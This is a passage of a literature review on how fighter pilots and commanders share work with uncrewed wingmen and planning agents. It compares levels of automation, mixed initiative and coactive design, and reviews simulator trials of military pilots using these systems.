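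Before the mission, the operator gives instructions through a playbook, as goals, tasks, partial plans or constraints. The software then presents a schedule of the information a commander is likely to need in each phase, and the operator edits it. Reviewing the schedule also makes the operator rehearse the mission mentally, which may reveal further information needs. The operator can add decision points, where the software will prompt the operator for a choice. The operator can also define alerts, such as one for any drone that is low on fuel and hasn't yet achieved its objective.

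During the mission, the software reports progress on the delegated tasks but omits the details of how the drones carry them out. The operator can still ask for any information, and can delegate more when overloaded. If an event needs a response sooner than a human is likely to decide, the software responds and informs the operator afterwards. When it presents a decision of its own, it also lists relevant kinds of information it lacked. For example, it might propose a route and note that it had no data on possible decoys, so that an operator who knows about them can correct the route.

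Whitlow and colleagues accepted that keeping the operator involved would sometimes produce a worse result in a particular case, but they saw it as a safeguard for the system's long-term performance. Their paper sets out a vision and reports no trials, so it can't show whether one person could supervise thirty drones this way.

The design also involves less negotiation than the programme's name suggests. The operator decides in advance many of the occasions when the software will initiate communication, and the software acts without consulting the operator mainly when there is no time to do so. Whitlow and colleagues call the underlying framework "adjustable autonomy", in which the automation takes on more or fewer duties as the situation requires.

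### A planner that can disagree

*The MMP* (Strenzke and Schulte, 2011) describes a planner that can identify problems in the operator's plan. Strenzke and Schulte built this Mixed-initiative Mission Planner at the Bundeswehr University in Munich for the crew of a transport helicopter with three reconnaissance drones. In their simulated mission, the helicopter carries troops across the front line through corridors that open only at certain times, and the drones check the routes and landing sites ahead of it. The helicopter's commander also directs the drones, assigning each a series of tasks such as crossing the line or searching an area.

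The design works as follows:

1. The commander enters tasks for the drones one by one. At any moment these may amount to only part of a plan.
2. One copy of the planning software takes the commander's tasks and the mission order as fixed. It evaluates whether the plan is feasible, works out when each task should start, and completes the plan by adding missing tasks. The result is the machine's best guess at what the commander has in mind.
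3. Another copy ignores the commander's tasks and generates a whole plan from the mission order alone.
4. An assistant program compares the costs of the two plans. Costs include risk to the crew and the aircraft, departures from the mission order, and the length of the flights.
5. If the commander's plan is unworkable, too costly or about to fall behind schedule, the assistant can give a warning, propose a change or, in some cases, act by itself. Otherwise it stays silent.

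In a typical exchange, the assistant announces that the first drone needs a follow-up task, and the commander presses a button to ask for a proposal. The assistant suggests a transit flight, the commander accepts, and the assistant confirms that it has added the task.

Two settings control how readily the assistant would interrupt with a complete new plan. One is how long it waits while both copies improve their plans, and the other is how much lower its own plan's cost must be. Strenzke and Schulte give 20 seconds and 10,000 cost points as an example. Horvitz's LookOut estimated whether the user wanted help, while the Munich assistant estimates how much its help would improve the plan, whether or not the commander wants it.

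The waiting time matters because the machine isn't always right. In one example, the plan based on the commander's tasks became better than the machine's own plan only after 16 seconds of computing, so an assistant that compared them sooner might have recommended the worse one. The software could also produce routes that were visibly longer than necessary. It started afresh with every request, so a new proposal might differ from the last in many ways and confuse the operator.

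German Army helicopter pilots tried the assistant in simulated missions, but at that stage it proposed complete new plans only in special cases. Two limitations would make the planner hard to use in a fighter. For the most demanding plans, of about 75 steps, the software needed 20 to 30 seconds to find a satisfactory solution, which is a long time when a missile is approaching. The simulated mission also left out much of the uncertainty that Jiang and Arkin describe, because only the aircraft under the commander's control moved, whereas a launcher on the SEAD mission may drive away while the software is still planning.

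### Is it only adaptive automation under another name?

*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) classifies flexible systems by who changes the machine's level of autonomy, and defines mixed-initiative systems as those that combine adaptable and adaptive automation. For instance, the machine might set the level when time is very short, and the human the rest of the time. By this definition, mixed initiative is just another way of setting levels, and PACT would qualify because both the pilot and the software can change a task's level.

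Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, credit mixed initiative with recognising that people and machines can work in parallel and that either can start the give and take. But they argue that, in practice, its designers still concentrate on who gets which task and who has the authority to act. They also see the influence of levels of automation in Allen's four degrees.

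The 1978 scale can describe some mixed-initiative behaviour. Unsolicited reporting fits easily into level 7, at which the computer always reports what it has done. A wingman that selects a target and then requests authorisation is at level 5. Even software that follows Horvitz's rule could be described as picking a level for each decision, such as level 5 when it asks and level 7 when it acts and reports.

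But levels leave out what the two parties tell each other. In the exchange about the fourth radar, the wingman proposed a division of work and gave a reason, the pilot answered with a fact the wingman lacked, and they agreed on a different division. A scale can show that the wingman needed the pilot's agreement, but not that the pilot's answer changed the plan. Software that only switches between levels can't use such an answer.

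The label alone doesn't show which kind of system it describes. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 86 papers on software for visual data analysis and found no consensus on what makes a system mixed-initiative. Jiang and Arkin surveyed 16 robotic systems and judged that eight weren't mixed-initiative, although their designers had described them that way. In one of the eight, a rescue robot looked for victims while a human steered, and neither could take over the other's job. In others, the human could intervene whenever necessary but the machine couldn't. In the planning software for NASA's Mars rovers, for example, every planning operation started with the user.

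Jiang and Arkin's test for mixed initiative is that each party must have the authority to take control from the other. This test is too loose for combat aircraft because robots that override a human only to avoid an obstacle pass it. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System would presumably pass too, although it is a clear case of adaptive automation. The test is also too strict, because it would exclude any strike that needs the pilot's approval, where the wingman could not take over the decision to fire.

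A better test, which a designer has to apply to one task at a time, has two parts. Either party must be able to start an exchange about the task without being asked, and the other's reply must be able to change who does the task or how. Ferguson and Allen (2005) likewise write that a good assistant must take the initiative as well as respond to it. They add that a system that rigidly controls the dialogue, such as a telephone menu, is hardly working with its user.

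PACT fails this test when its software changes a level, because the software follows conditions the pilot agreed to before the flight, which leaves nothing to discuss. The DARPA design passes only in part because so many of its exchanges are scheduled. The Munich planner passes for the drones' tasks because the assistant can object to the commander's plan, the commander can accept or reject what it proposes, and the plan changes accordingly. The strike on the SEAD mission could also pass if the wingman may propose that it shoot instead of the F-35. The pilot would keep the authority to approve the shot whichever aircraft fired.

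## Which model should adapt better when the mission changes?

The obvious argument for mixed initiative is that a wingman that can negotiate ought to cope better with surprises than one that follows a profile set before takeoff. Only one group appears to have compared the two models directly for a fighter and its uncrewed wingmen. Stensrud and colleagues presented their comparison, which uses the SEAD mission as its case, in a 2023 conference paper and published a revised version as a journal article in 2024. The two versions disagree in places. The group argues from theory and then checks the argument against workshops with military officers, but ran no experiment.

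Their comparison depends on a mission's complexity, which is the number of elements in the environment and of relations among them, and its dynamics, which is how fast the elements change. On the SEAD mission, complexity depends on how many radars, missile launchers and command posts the enemy has, and dynamics depends on an additional threat from the air, such as enemy fighters. Stensrud and colleagues keep the number of friendly aircraft and the number of targets the team must hit constant, so a more complex mission means the same job inside a larger defence network. The two features partly overlap, because four enemy fighters make the situation change quickly and also add four elements.

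The criterion for comparing the models is coordination, which Stensrud and colleagues define as integrating interests, understanding and activities to reach a common goal. Coordination therefore takes more than a sensible division of tasks. A pilot and a wingman could agree on who jams which radar and still coordinate badly because they have different information about where the launchers are.

### Coordinating by plan or by feedback

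Researchers who study organisations and decision-making distinguish coordination by plan, in which a team settles beforehand who does what, from coordination by feedback, in which the team adjusts as it learns what has happened. Plans are good for scheduling problems, and feedback for unforeseen events. In the Norwegian analysis, levels of automation rely mainly on plans and mixed initiative relies more on feedback.

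Suppose the planner of the SEAD mission knows of three radars. The wingman is to jam the northern one at 10:05, and the F-35 is to fire at the launcher beside it two minutes later. If everything is where the planner expected, neither aircraft has to transmit. If the launcher has moved, the timetable is useless, and the wingman has to report this in time for the pilot to do something else.

Complexity makes planning harder because the planner has to split the mission into parts and assign each to one aircraft. The number of possible relations grows faster than the number of elements. For example, n radars form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three radars form 3 pairs and ten form 45. If the radars cover one another, jamming one affects how safe it is to approach the next, so the planner can't assign the two jobs independently. The aircraft then have to exchange more information while they work. Fast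 change makes planning harder even in a small network, because the planner can't predict which tasks will come up or which aircraft will be better placed to do them.

Stensrud and colleagues conclude that levels of automation suit simple, stable missions, where little communication is needed, and that feedback-based designs suit complex, changing missions.

### Coactive design as a third option

The comparison also includes coactive design, the method that starts from what human and machine need from each other. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, wanted robots to work less like remotely operated tools or independent automatons and more like teammates who depend on one another. They ask designers to provide for three things, which *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024), a survey, defines in terms that apply to both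 human and machine:

- Observability: each can observe the relevant parts of the other's status, and what the other knows about the team, the task and the environment.
- Predictability: each can predict the other's actions well enough to rely on them when planning its own.
- Directability: each can direct the other's behaviour.

In a strike by the wingman on the SEAD mission, for example, the pilot needs to see how old the target's position data is before approving the shot, and the wingman needs notice that the F-35 is about to turn away. Each must be able to predict where the other will be at missile launch. The pilot must be able to call off the strike, and the wingman must be able to request that the F-35 stay out of its line of fire.

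*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a thesis, describes coactive design as a cycle. Designers identify what the task requires, the alternative ways to do it and how the parties depend on each other in each case. They choose which dependencies to support and build that support into the system. Then they evaluate the change, using people's feedback and an analysis of performance, and start again. A team from the Florida institute where Johnson worked designed its operator interface this way for the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, and a later analysis credited the method with contributing to the team's success. The contest involved no enemy, however, and the 2024 survey criticises coactive design for neglecting robustness and security. That would be a serious omission for a wingman whose opponents want to mislead it about what it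 observes.

Stensrud and colleagues expect coactive design to do best when a lot changes, because the pilot and wingman keep sharing their status and can still predict each other's actions. They imagine a wingman that follows a group of F-35s on an ordinary SEAD mission while a mission commander monitors them. The wingman learns how the aircraft depend on one another and gradually finds ways to contribute, which might include taking a position at the rear rather than flying ahead to scout or shoot. Stensrud and colleagues doubt that a designer could find such a role by breaking the mission into tasks beforehand.

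Their theoretical verdicts, which are the same in both versions, come to this:

| Mission | Levels of automation | Mixed initiative | Coactive design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | High coordination, because it is easy to define who can do what | High coordination, but perhaps needlessly elaborate | High coordination, but with more feedback than necessary |
| High complexity | Difficult, because it is hard to split up and delegate the work | Good, but with few means of feedback and adjustment | Good, if the parties can observe, predict and handle several tasks at once |
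| Low dynamics | Good, because the next tasks are predictable | Good, because human and machine actions are easy to sequence | Good, but feedback is seldom necessary |
| High dynamics | Difficult, because it is hard to predict what to delegate | Good, but with few means of adjusting to sudden changes in who does what | Good, because continuous feedback helps prediction |

### Problems with the theory

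The criticism in the last row is hard to reconcile with the definition of mixed initiative. At the highest of Allen's four degrees, which Stensrud and colleagues adopt, the parties negotiate their roles as they go, so the system is meant to handle changes in who does what. The criticism applies better to the three lower degrees.

Coactive design is also odd to compare with the other two, because it is a method for designers. A designer could use it on a wingman with fixed levels, to work out what the pilot has to see before approving a strike at level 5. Stensrud and colleagues treat it as a way of working in which pilot and wingman constantly share information and help each other, so their three options differ partly in how much information the two share. The option with the most sharing unsurprisingly does best on paper when much changes, but someone in the cockpit needs time to use that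 information.

A bigger problem is that dynamics, as they define it, covers only the speed of a change, not whether anyone foresaw it. A rule can handle a fast change if somebody foresaw it. The PACT contract for chaff, for example, can reduce the computer's authority when supplies run low, without any discussion. Negotiation can handle an unforeseen change if there is time to talk. But if an unknown radar starts guiding a missile towards the F-35, a wingman with a standing rule to jam any radar that does this would act at once, while one that started negotiating might still be waiting for an answer when the missile arrived.

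Stensrud and colleagues partly recognise this. They warn that mixed initiative, and coactive design even more so, may at first be too reactive for time-critical tasks, and they accept that levels that change in flight can meet some of the demands of a changing mission. The table omits both points. When they are included, the case against levels in highly dynamic missions is strong only for changes that nobody wrote a rule for.

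Feedback also depends on the wingman's radio link. An enemy that sends up fighters will probably try to jam that link as well, so the aircraft may lose contact just when the mission starts to change quickly. The wingman then has only its plan to follow, even if the plan is out of date. Stensrud and colleagues say that coordination between F-35s and wingmen in such conditions needs more study.

### What the workshops add

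Stensrud and colleagues rated the three designs themselves, drawing on their experience from the workshops, rather than having the officers vote. They call the ratings preliminary, and they do not report how many officers took part or how they turned the discussions into ratings. Two Norwegian F-35 pilots also advised them, one specifically on what the designs would mean for flying with a wingman.

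They rated coordination and its cost separately. They left out low dynamics because they considered fast change the critical issue, so no ratings specifically cover stable missions. Each entry below gives the coordination rating first and the cost rating second.

| Mission | Levels of automation | Mixed initiative | Coactive design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity, 2023 version | High / medium | Very high / high | Medium / high |
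| Low complexity, 2024 version | Low / medium | High / high | Medium / high |
| High complexity, both versions | High / high | High / high | Medium / medium |
| High dynamics, both versions | Medium / high | High / high | Medium / medium |

For simple missions, the coordination rating for levels fell from high to low between the versions, and the one for mixed initiative fell from very high to high. The article doesn't explain either change. "Low" could be a misprint, but that wouldn't explain why mixed initiative moved too. It could also mean that a simple mission needs little coordination, rather than that the coordination is poor. But Stensrud and colleagues describe coactive design's coordination as "better" in complex missions than in simple ones, so they do seem to be rating quality. (They rate it medium in both.)

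The ratings changed between the 2023 and 2024 versions, but the conclusion in both is that levels are preferable in simple, stable missions. The 2023 ratings gave this some support, since levels coordinated well and had a medium cost rating. In the 2024 ratings, levels coordinate worse than either alternative in simple missions, and their only advantage is a lower cost rating.

For complex missions, the ratings show that levels of automation coordinate as well as mixed initiative and take the same high effort. This contradicts the theory that levels are difficult to use in such missions because nobody can split up the work. The reason given for the effort is that the planner has to define in great detail what to delegate, so perhaps a planner can split up a complex mission, given enough time. In that case, complexity is mainly a reason to plan for longer, and the argument for mixed initiative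 has to rest on missions that change quickly.

There the ratings favour mixed initiative by one step. Its coordination is rated high and that of levels of automation medium, and both are costly. Nothing else in the ratings supports the claim that mixed initiative copes better with fast change.

Mixed initiative is demanding in the other conditions as well. In simple missions, the parties still have to interact while they work. In complex ones, the exchanges may accumulate and overload the team, so designers have to find cleverer ways for pilot and wingman to interact. When things change fast, the pilot has to prioritize tasks and leave the details alone, which requires well-rehearsed procedures and advanced technology. Yet both versions also describe levels of automation and mixed initiative as the less demanding options for simple, stable missions.

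Coactive design has lower coordination than mixed initiative in every row, including the two where the theory predicted it would excel. Its advantage is that it is the only design with less than a high cost when missions are complex or change fast. That advantage depends on having a repertoire of plays to choose from when the situation changes.

"Cost" covers several things that are hard to add together. For levels, much of it is planning before takeoff. For mixed initiative, some of it is the expense of building an interface, and some is the demand on the pilot in flight. It may be worth spending an hour of a planner's time on the ground to save ten seconds of a pilot's time near a missile site, but both appear in the ratings as "high". Stensrud and colleagues acknowledge that they treat costs very generally. They suggest that later studies count the attention a pilot spends on the wingman,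 as well as the expense of crews, maintenance and software development. They also argue that levels may take more of the pilot's attention than mixed initiative and make the pilot more dependent on the wingman, but the ratings don't show these effects separately.

### The proposed experiment

To test their claims, Stensrud and colleagues propose an experiment with eight conditions. The wingman's software would have either a "deliberate" architecture, which relies on inputs and rules that designers can foresee, or a "reactive" one, which responds to new information as it comes in. Each architecture would be tested in four environments that combine low or high complexity with low or high dynamics. In every condition, the researchers would measure how appropriate levels of automation, mixed initiative and coactive design are.

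They expect the deliberate software to do best in simple, stable conditions with a pilot who delegates a lot, and the reactive software to do better in complex, changing conditions when combined with mixed initiative or coactive design. But they also expect the reactive software to need more specific instructions, which the pilot would have to give during the busiest part of the mission.

Researchers could raise complexity in a simulator by adding enemy units that the team hasn't detected, and raise dynamics by making units appear and disappear more often. They could include real drones if the drones' sensors could respond to simulated enemies. The experiment would fill a gap in the workshop ratings, which treat complexity and dynamics separately and so don't cover missions that have both. But the researchers would still have to define "appropriateness" and decide in advance how to weigh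 competing outcomes, since a design might help the team destroy more missile sites but also exhaust the pilot.

Nobody appears to have published results from this experiment. *Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Stensrud, Simonsen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different experiment, which would vary the automation and autonomy of surveillance drones rather than compare the three designs. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) reports on a course in which operators managed up to three drones each. Alerts sometimes overwhelmed the operators, who then missed cues or responded late. This gives some support to the worry about overload, but the course used only one design, so it offers no comparison.

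### A related test with drones that drop out

In *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues compared mixed initiative with manual task assignment while a mission changed, though the mission was disaster response. Twenty pairs of people, mostly computer science students, searched for targets with six simulated drones. One partner watched the camera pictures and the other assigned the drones to tasks, either by hand or with the help of planning software.

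The software considered each drone's travel time, its suitability for a task and the task's priority. If the human assigned a drone to a specific place, the software removed that drone's other options and adjusted the rest of the plan to fit. If a drone dropped out, the software proposed a new plan, which the human could check and change. Each pair worked both ways, first in a run without losses and then in one where three drones dropped out unexpectedly.

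The people who assigned the drones rated their workload on the NASA-TLX as follows:

| | No drones lost | Three drones lost |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning by hand | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Mixed initiative | 35.2 | 29.9 |

The effect of the software on workload depended on whether drones dropped out (p = 0.024). This fits the Norwegian theory, in which feedback is an unnecessary burden while nothing changes but becomes useful once the plan fails. However, the two methods were only about one point apart when drones were lost. Most of the crossover comes from the fall in the mixed-initiative workload ratings, from 35.2 to 29.9. The run with losses always came second, so people may have just got used to the software.

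The software saved people effort in the runs with losses, where they made an average of 32 fewer mouse clicks with it than without it. They also completed more tasks, 5.9 against 2.6, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). Ramchurn and colleagues found no effect on the number of targets discovered, which was the purpose of the search. The study also does not show how mixed initiative would compare with a well-chosen profile of levels, because it compared the software with assigning every drone by hand, the lowest level on the scale.

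### Combining the designs

Some participants wanted to add planning to the mixed-initiative system. One asked for a way to tell the software in advance, "if this UAV drops out then do this". Others sent two drones to an important area so the software could give the whole job to one if the other failed. They wanted to plan for a foreseeable change and leave the software to handle the details when it happened.

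Stensrud and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for fighters. They know of no single design that meets every need, so they recommend combining designs, with detailed delegation before the mission and feedback from the wingman and its surroundings when the plan needs adjusting. Plays, for instance, could make a coactive wingman easier to predict. They also suggest a planner that generates new goals in flight, taking into account both the roles set beforehand and who is best placed at the moment. On the SEAD mission, the wingman might follow a fixed plan and fly to its position in radio silence. Once it starts jamming, the wingman can begin to report and negotiate, because the enemy already knows it is there.

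If the models are combined, somebody has to decide when to switch between them. The 2024 proposal for surveillance drones includes a training schedule for this. As a simple, stable mission becomes more complex, the operator uses levels of automation to redefine what the drones do by themselves. If the mission starts changing faster, the operator switches to mixed initiative for some tasks, and if it becomes both complex and fast-changing, to coactive design. When the mission calms down, the operator returns to levels. Using levels as the first response to growing complexity matches the workshop ratings more closely than it matches the theory.

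The schedule works only if the operator anticipates the change, and Stensrud and colleagues note that time pressure, a heavy task load and fatigue make this harder. They propose simulator missions in which conditions worsen and then improve, so that operators practise switching in both directions and learn from wrong choices. A fighter pilot would have to make the same judgement while flying the aircraft.

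## What happened when military pilots worked with a planning agent?

For more than a decade, the Institute of Flight Systems at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich has put military pilots in simulators and had them direct drones with the help of a planning agent, software that fits tasks into a mission plan for several aircraft and may propose changes. The institute took measurements in these trials, whereas the Norwegian ratings came from theory and discussion. Most of the trials had only eight or ten participants, and the people who ran them had usually also designed the system.

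The institute's earlier designs gave the machines more freedom. Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, describe two of them. In one, the pilot gave a mission goal to as many as five drones, and the agents aboard them negotiated who would do what. In fast-jet simulator trials, this harmed the pilots' situation awareness and control and led to complacency, which means checking a machine less than its reliability warrants. In the other, four drone agents worked as the pilot's partners and pursued the mission goal on their own initiative, but the team could behave in complex ways that the pilot found hard to follow. The later systems have a single planning agent in the pilot's own aircraft, and the drones carry out the plan it makes with the pilot.

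### Planning by hand and with the agent

Heilemann and colleagues recruited eight German Air Force aircrew, four from the Eurofighter and four from the Tornado, who each had between 480 and 3,500 flight hours. The aircrew flew two simulated missions with the agent and two in which they planned by hand. In each mission, a fighter and its combat drones had to scout and attack an important target, assess the damage and scout some lesser targets. New orders arrived in flight, and missile sites appeared without warning.

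To delegate a task, the pilot picked a target on the map, chose an action and put it into the mission plan, which the display showed as a timeline for each aircraft. The agent accepted four degrees of detail at this last step:

- Team: the agent chooses both the aircraft and the place in the plan.
- Vehicle: the pilot chooses the drone, and the agent finds the best place in its list of tasks.
- Position: the pilot chooses the drone and the order of its tasks, and the agent works out the timing.
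- Time: the pilot also fixes the start time, which the agent has to keep.

If a new task delayed an old one, the agent also rescheduled any task that depended on the old one. On the SEAD mission, for example, the F-35's strike might have to wait until the wingman had jammed a radar. If the pilot gave the wingman another job first, the agent would delay both the jamming and the strike.

Pilots delegated a task 0.9 seconds faster on average with the agent than by hand (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 1.62 seconds, p = 0.006). This difference was small compared with how much delegation times varied, at about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.27). If the times followed a bell curve, a random delegation with the agent would be faster than a random one by hand about 58% of the time.

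Heilemann and colleagues calculated the average saving of 0.9 seconds after excluding every delegation that took longer than 20 seconds. Many more of these were done by hand than with the agent, so the average saving over all delegations was probably greater. The slow cases were mainly ones in which other tasks depended on the new one. Heilemann and colleagues analysed those tasks separately, excluding only times over 30 seconds, and found that delegation was clearly faster with the agent (p < 0.001). The agent therefore helped a lot when one change affected the rest of the plan, but made little difference to simple tasks.

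However, the p-value of 0.006 overstates the certainty. The test treated 417 delegations as independent, but they came from only eight people, each of whom probably worked at a fairly consistent speed.

The aircrew made three planning errors by hand and two with the agent, too few errors to show that the agent prevents them. Finding and fixing an error took about 180 seconds by hand and about 20 seconds with the agent, because the agent pointed out the conflict. These averages come from only five errors, but the difference is large, and it matters because three minutes is a long time to fly near missile sites with a faulty plan.

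These results don't show that a flexible division of work is better than a fixed one, because the study compared the agent with manual planning, the lowest level of automation. An agent that always let the pilot choose the drone and always found the place in the plan itself might have saved just as much time. To test whether flexibility helped, the researchers would have had to give the aircrew a version of the agent limited to one degree of detail.

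### How much the pilots left to the agent

For tasks that needed a single drone, the aircrew mostly chose both the drone and the order of its tasks. Some did so almost every time. Others preferred to choose only the drone, and one either specified the task's position in the order or left everything to the agent. Heilemann and colleagues take this as a sign that the aircrew weren't overloaded, since an overloaded pilot would have let the agent decide. But their simulator made flying the fighter easy, on the assumption that future jets will need little manual flying, so pilots with less attention to spare might have delegated differently.

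Some jobs, such as finding a target, attacking it and checking the damage, needed several aircraft. The aircrew could delegate each part to a drone or hand the whole job to the agent as a "team task". They used team tasks in 81% of these situations, and this was on average 9.5 seconds faster than delegating each part (p < 0.001). The aircrew may have planned the more awkward situations piece by piece, which could explain part of the difference.

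The agent split the team tasks into 105 smaller tasks and assigned them to aircraft. Three of the aircrew later reassigned nine of these, all of which the agent had given to their own crewed fighter rather than to a drone. Someone who never checked the other 96 assignments would also have left them alone, so the low number of changes isn't evidence that those assignments were good. Heilemann and colleagues had not built any faults into the agent, and they recommend doing so in future studies.

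After the same aircrew flew full missions with six different mixes of aircraft, the researchers also concluded that delegation may take too long in an emergency. The agent might then have to start making the plan itself.

### Help that the pilot didn't ask for

The institute had already tested this in 2020 with eight active German Air Force pilots. Heilemann and Schulte, in *Experimental Evaluation of an Adaptive Planning Assistance System in Manned Unmanned Teaming*, compared three ways for the agent to respond when a missile site appeared:

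- Hint: a message describes the missing task, and the pilot has to create it and assign it to a drone.
- Simplification: the message also names the most suitable drone, and the pilot can accept with one press.
- Take-over: the agent assigns the task at once and informs the pilot, who can press "decline" to restore the old plan.

The task was usually to attack the site with an anti-radar missile. Each pilot flew three missions, one with each kind of help, and every mission contained four threats. The new site might endanger a target the team was going to attack, a drone, both the fighter and a drone, or only the planned route. The rules of engagement required the pilots to fly around a site that threatened only the route, but the researchers set up the agent to recommend attacking it anyway, to see how pilots dealt with bad advice.

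Hints did badly. They increased the pilots' workload when a drone or the fighter was in danger, because the pilot had to dismiss the message as well as deal with the site. Pilots also took much longer to respond when their own aircraft was threatened, since they evaded first and delegated afterwards. With simplification, pilots handled a proposal as quickly when the fighter was threatened as when only a drone was. With take-over, the agent had already assigned the countermeasure.

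The pilots disliked strong intervention when the threat was low. When the fighter was in danger, they found take-over more appropriate than simplification, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. The results for a threat to a drone alone are less clear. Heilemann and Schulte report in their abstract that pilots welcomed take-over when the drones were threatened, but in their conclusion they report that pilots criticised it.

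Time pressure doesn't fully explain the preferences either. When the site threatened only a future target, the pilots had enough time to deal with it themselves, but they still wanted more than a hint. They also rated the agent's wrong take-overs on the route more favourably than the researchers thought they should. Heilemann and Schulte suggest this was because the pilots could undo the mistake with one press. That would matter for a wingman, since a pilot can undo a bad assignment only before the missile leaves the drone.

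Simplification and take-over saved time but did not reduce rated workload, although the researchers had expected them to. The pilots rated their workload afterwards while watching a replay, giving one rating for working with the help and one for working without it. All three missions included help, so the rating without it was apparently a guess.

### Letting the amount of help vary

In the 2020 trial, the kind of help stayed the same throughout a mission. Two years earlier, the institute had tested an agent for transport helicopters that changed its level of automation with the situation. That agent built on Strenzke and Schulte's earlier work on a mixed-initiative planner. *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution* (Strenzke, 2019) evaluated the planner mainly through the opinions of eight army aviators.

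The 2018 trial also had eight participants, one serving and seven former military helicopter pilots, who flew in crews of two with three reconnaissance drones. One pilot flew the helicopter while the other, the commander, planned its route and gave the drones their tasks. After two days of training, each crew flew five missions lasting between 31 and 71 minutes.

The agent's designers wanted it to intervene as little and as late as possible, so that the commander could solve a problem first and would know the plan. They also wanted it to accept a good enough plan, because they believed people seldom look for the best one. The agent had three modes. In silent mode, it only corrected errors. In incremental mode, it proposed one step at a time, such as a new route around a threat. In extensive mode, it proposed several steps together, such as a new helicopter route and the drone tasks to go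 with it. Each kind of situation had a usual mode, but the agent could use more automation if it estimated that the commander was overloaded.

| Situation | Usual mode | What the commanders did |
|---|---|---|
| Planning before takeoff | Silent | The agent switched to incremental mode in 6 of 20 cases, and they ignored or rejected every proposal |
| A new threat on the route | Incremental | They accepted 13 of 18 proposals |
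| A new mission objective in flight | Extensive | They accepted the proposal in 90% of cases |

On the ground, pilots thought the agent's proposals were unnecessary and slowed them down. Most preferred the agent to stay silent, although one would have liked a complete plan to start from. In the air, some wanted more help with threats than the agent gave, and asked for the new route and the matching drone task in one message. After a change of objective, the pilots were happy with the amount of help. Their main complaint was that some proposals were hard to understand, especially those about a part of the map that wasn't on the screen.

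These results fit the idea that a pilot needs more help when more has changed. But the agent used each mode in only one kind of situation, so the trial can't separate the effect of the mode from that of the situation. Commanders might have accepted extensive proposals after a threat just as readily, or incremental ones after a change of objective. The trial also didn't include an agent that stayed in one mode for comparison.

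An associate system, a separate program that acts like an extra crew member, can decide when the planner should do more. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) explains how it works. The system infers what the crew are doing from their gaze, their use of the controls and what they say. It compares this with the tasks the plan requires and predicts when the crew will have too many at once. If the crew are neglecting a problem but have capacity to spare, the system directs their attention to it. If they have no capacity to spare, it simplifies the task, for instance by raising the planner's level of automation. It takes over a task only when the crew can't cope and the risk is high.

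In one mission, a commander was busy with one drone and forgot to send another to check the next part of the route. The associate system raised the planner's level, and the planner proposed the missing task. Because the task was urgent, the associate system accepted the proposal without the commander's input. The commander learned only the result, and later called this very helpful.

Brand and Schulte reviewed 45 interventions with the crews. The pilots found 87% of them useful and 93% suited to the situation, but clearly understood the type of intervention in only 78% of cases. The system prevented the loss of the helicopter several times, for example by lowering the landing gear just before touchdown. Brand and Schulte did not test any hypotheses or compare versions of the system. They argue that small trials in complex, realistic missions can show what is likely to happen in a real cockpit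 but rarely isolate the cause.

### A comparison of fixed levels

*Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications* (Roth and Schulte, 2022) came closer to isolating the effect of the level of automation. Ten military helicopter pilots each flew six missions of 10 to 15 minutes with three drones. During the missions, other units, such as ground convoys, asked to borrow a drone, and the pilot had to fit the request into the plan. In two missions the pilots did this by hand. In two others the agent offered a range of workable solutions without ranking them, and in the remaining two it proposed the one it rated best, which the pilot could change. These conditions correspond roughly to levels 1, 2 and 3 on the 1978 scale. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour any one level.

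| | By hand | Several alternatives | One proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to deal with a request | 25.2 s | 17.9 s | 16.7 s |
| Rated workload, from 0 to 6 | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |

Most of the time saved came from having the agent work out the options. Having it choose one as well saved only another 1.3 seconds, but also reduced the effort of comparing them. The buttons for manual planning were further apart on the screen, which may account for some of the difference.

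When the researchers froze the simulation and asked the pilots to mark where their drones were, the marks were about 25% further off if the agent had offered a single proposal than if the pilots had planned by hand. When the agent had offered several alternatives, the marks were about as accurate as after planning by hand. Roth and Schulte think working through a decision helps a pilot remember it. They describe all these differences as trends because the results weren't statistically significant.

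If the trends are real, the best level of automation depends on what the pilot needs most. A pilot evading a missile may want the single proposal, which is slightly faster, while one who has to keep track of the drones may be better off with the alternatives.

### Proposing a solution or criticising the pilot's

An agent can also let the pilot decide first, then object if it finds a problem, which is the "monitor" relationship in Miller's list. In *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit*, a doctoral thesis on directing drones from a fighter cockpit, Dudek (2025) compared this approach with an agent that proposes a solution at the start.

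Eight fighter pilots planned drone attacks against groups of objects, with a new group appearing every 20 seconds. Each group had a main target, usually surrounded by both hostile and neutral objects. The pilot chose the direction of the attack and the type of fuse, trying to destroy everything hostile without damaging anything neutral. The display showed the expected damage. In one mission, the agent filled in both settings and the pilot could change them. In the other, the pilot filled them in and the agent offered a better solution if it found one. The pilot could accept the agent's solution or keep the original. Dudek deliberately made the agent fail on 4 of the 24 groups in each mission.

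Dudek had expected proposals to work better when the agent was right and criticism to work better when it was wrong. The first expectation held. With proposals, the pilots attacked more groups, worked faster, reported less workload and sent fewer attacks with wrong settings. The second held only in part. The pilots noticed the critic's mistakes more clearly, but those mistakes confused them more often and seemed harder to correct. They also considered the critic less reliable, although both agents failed equally often.

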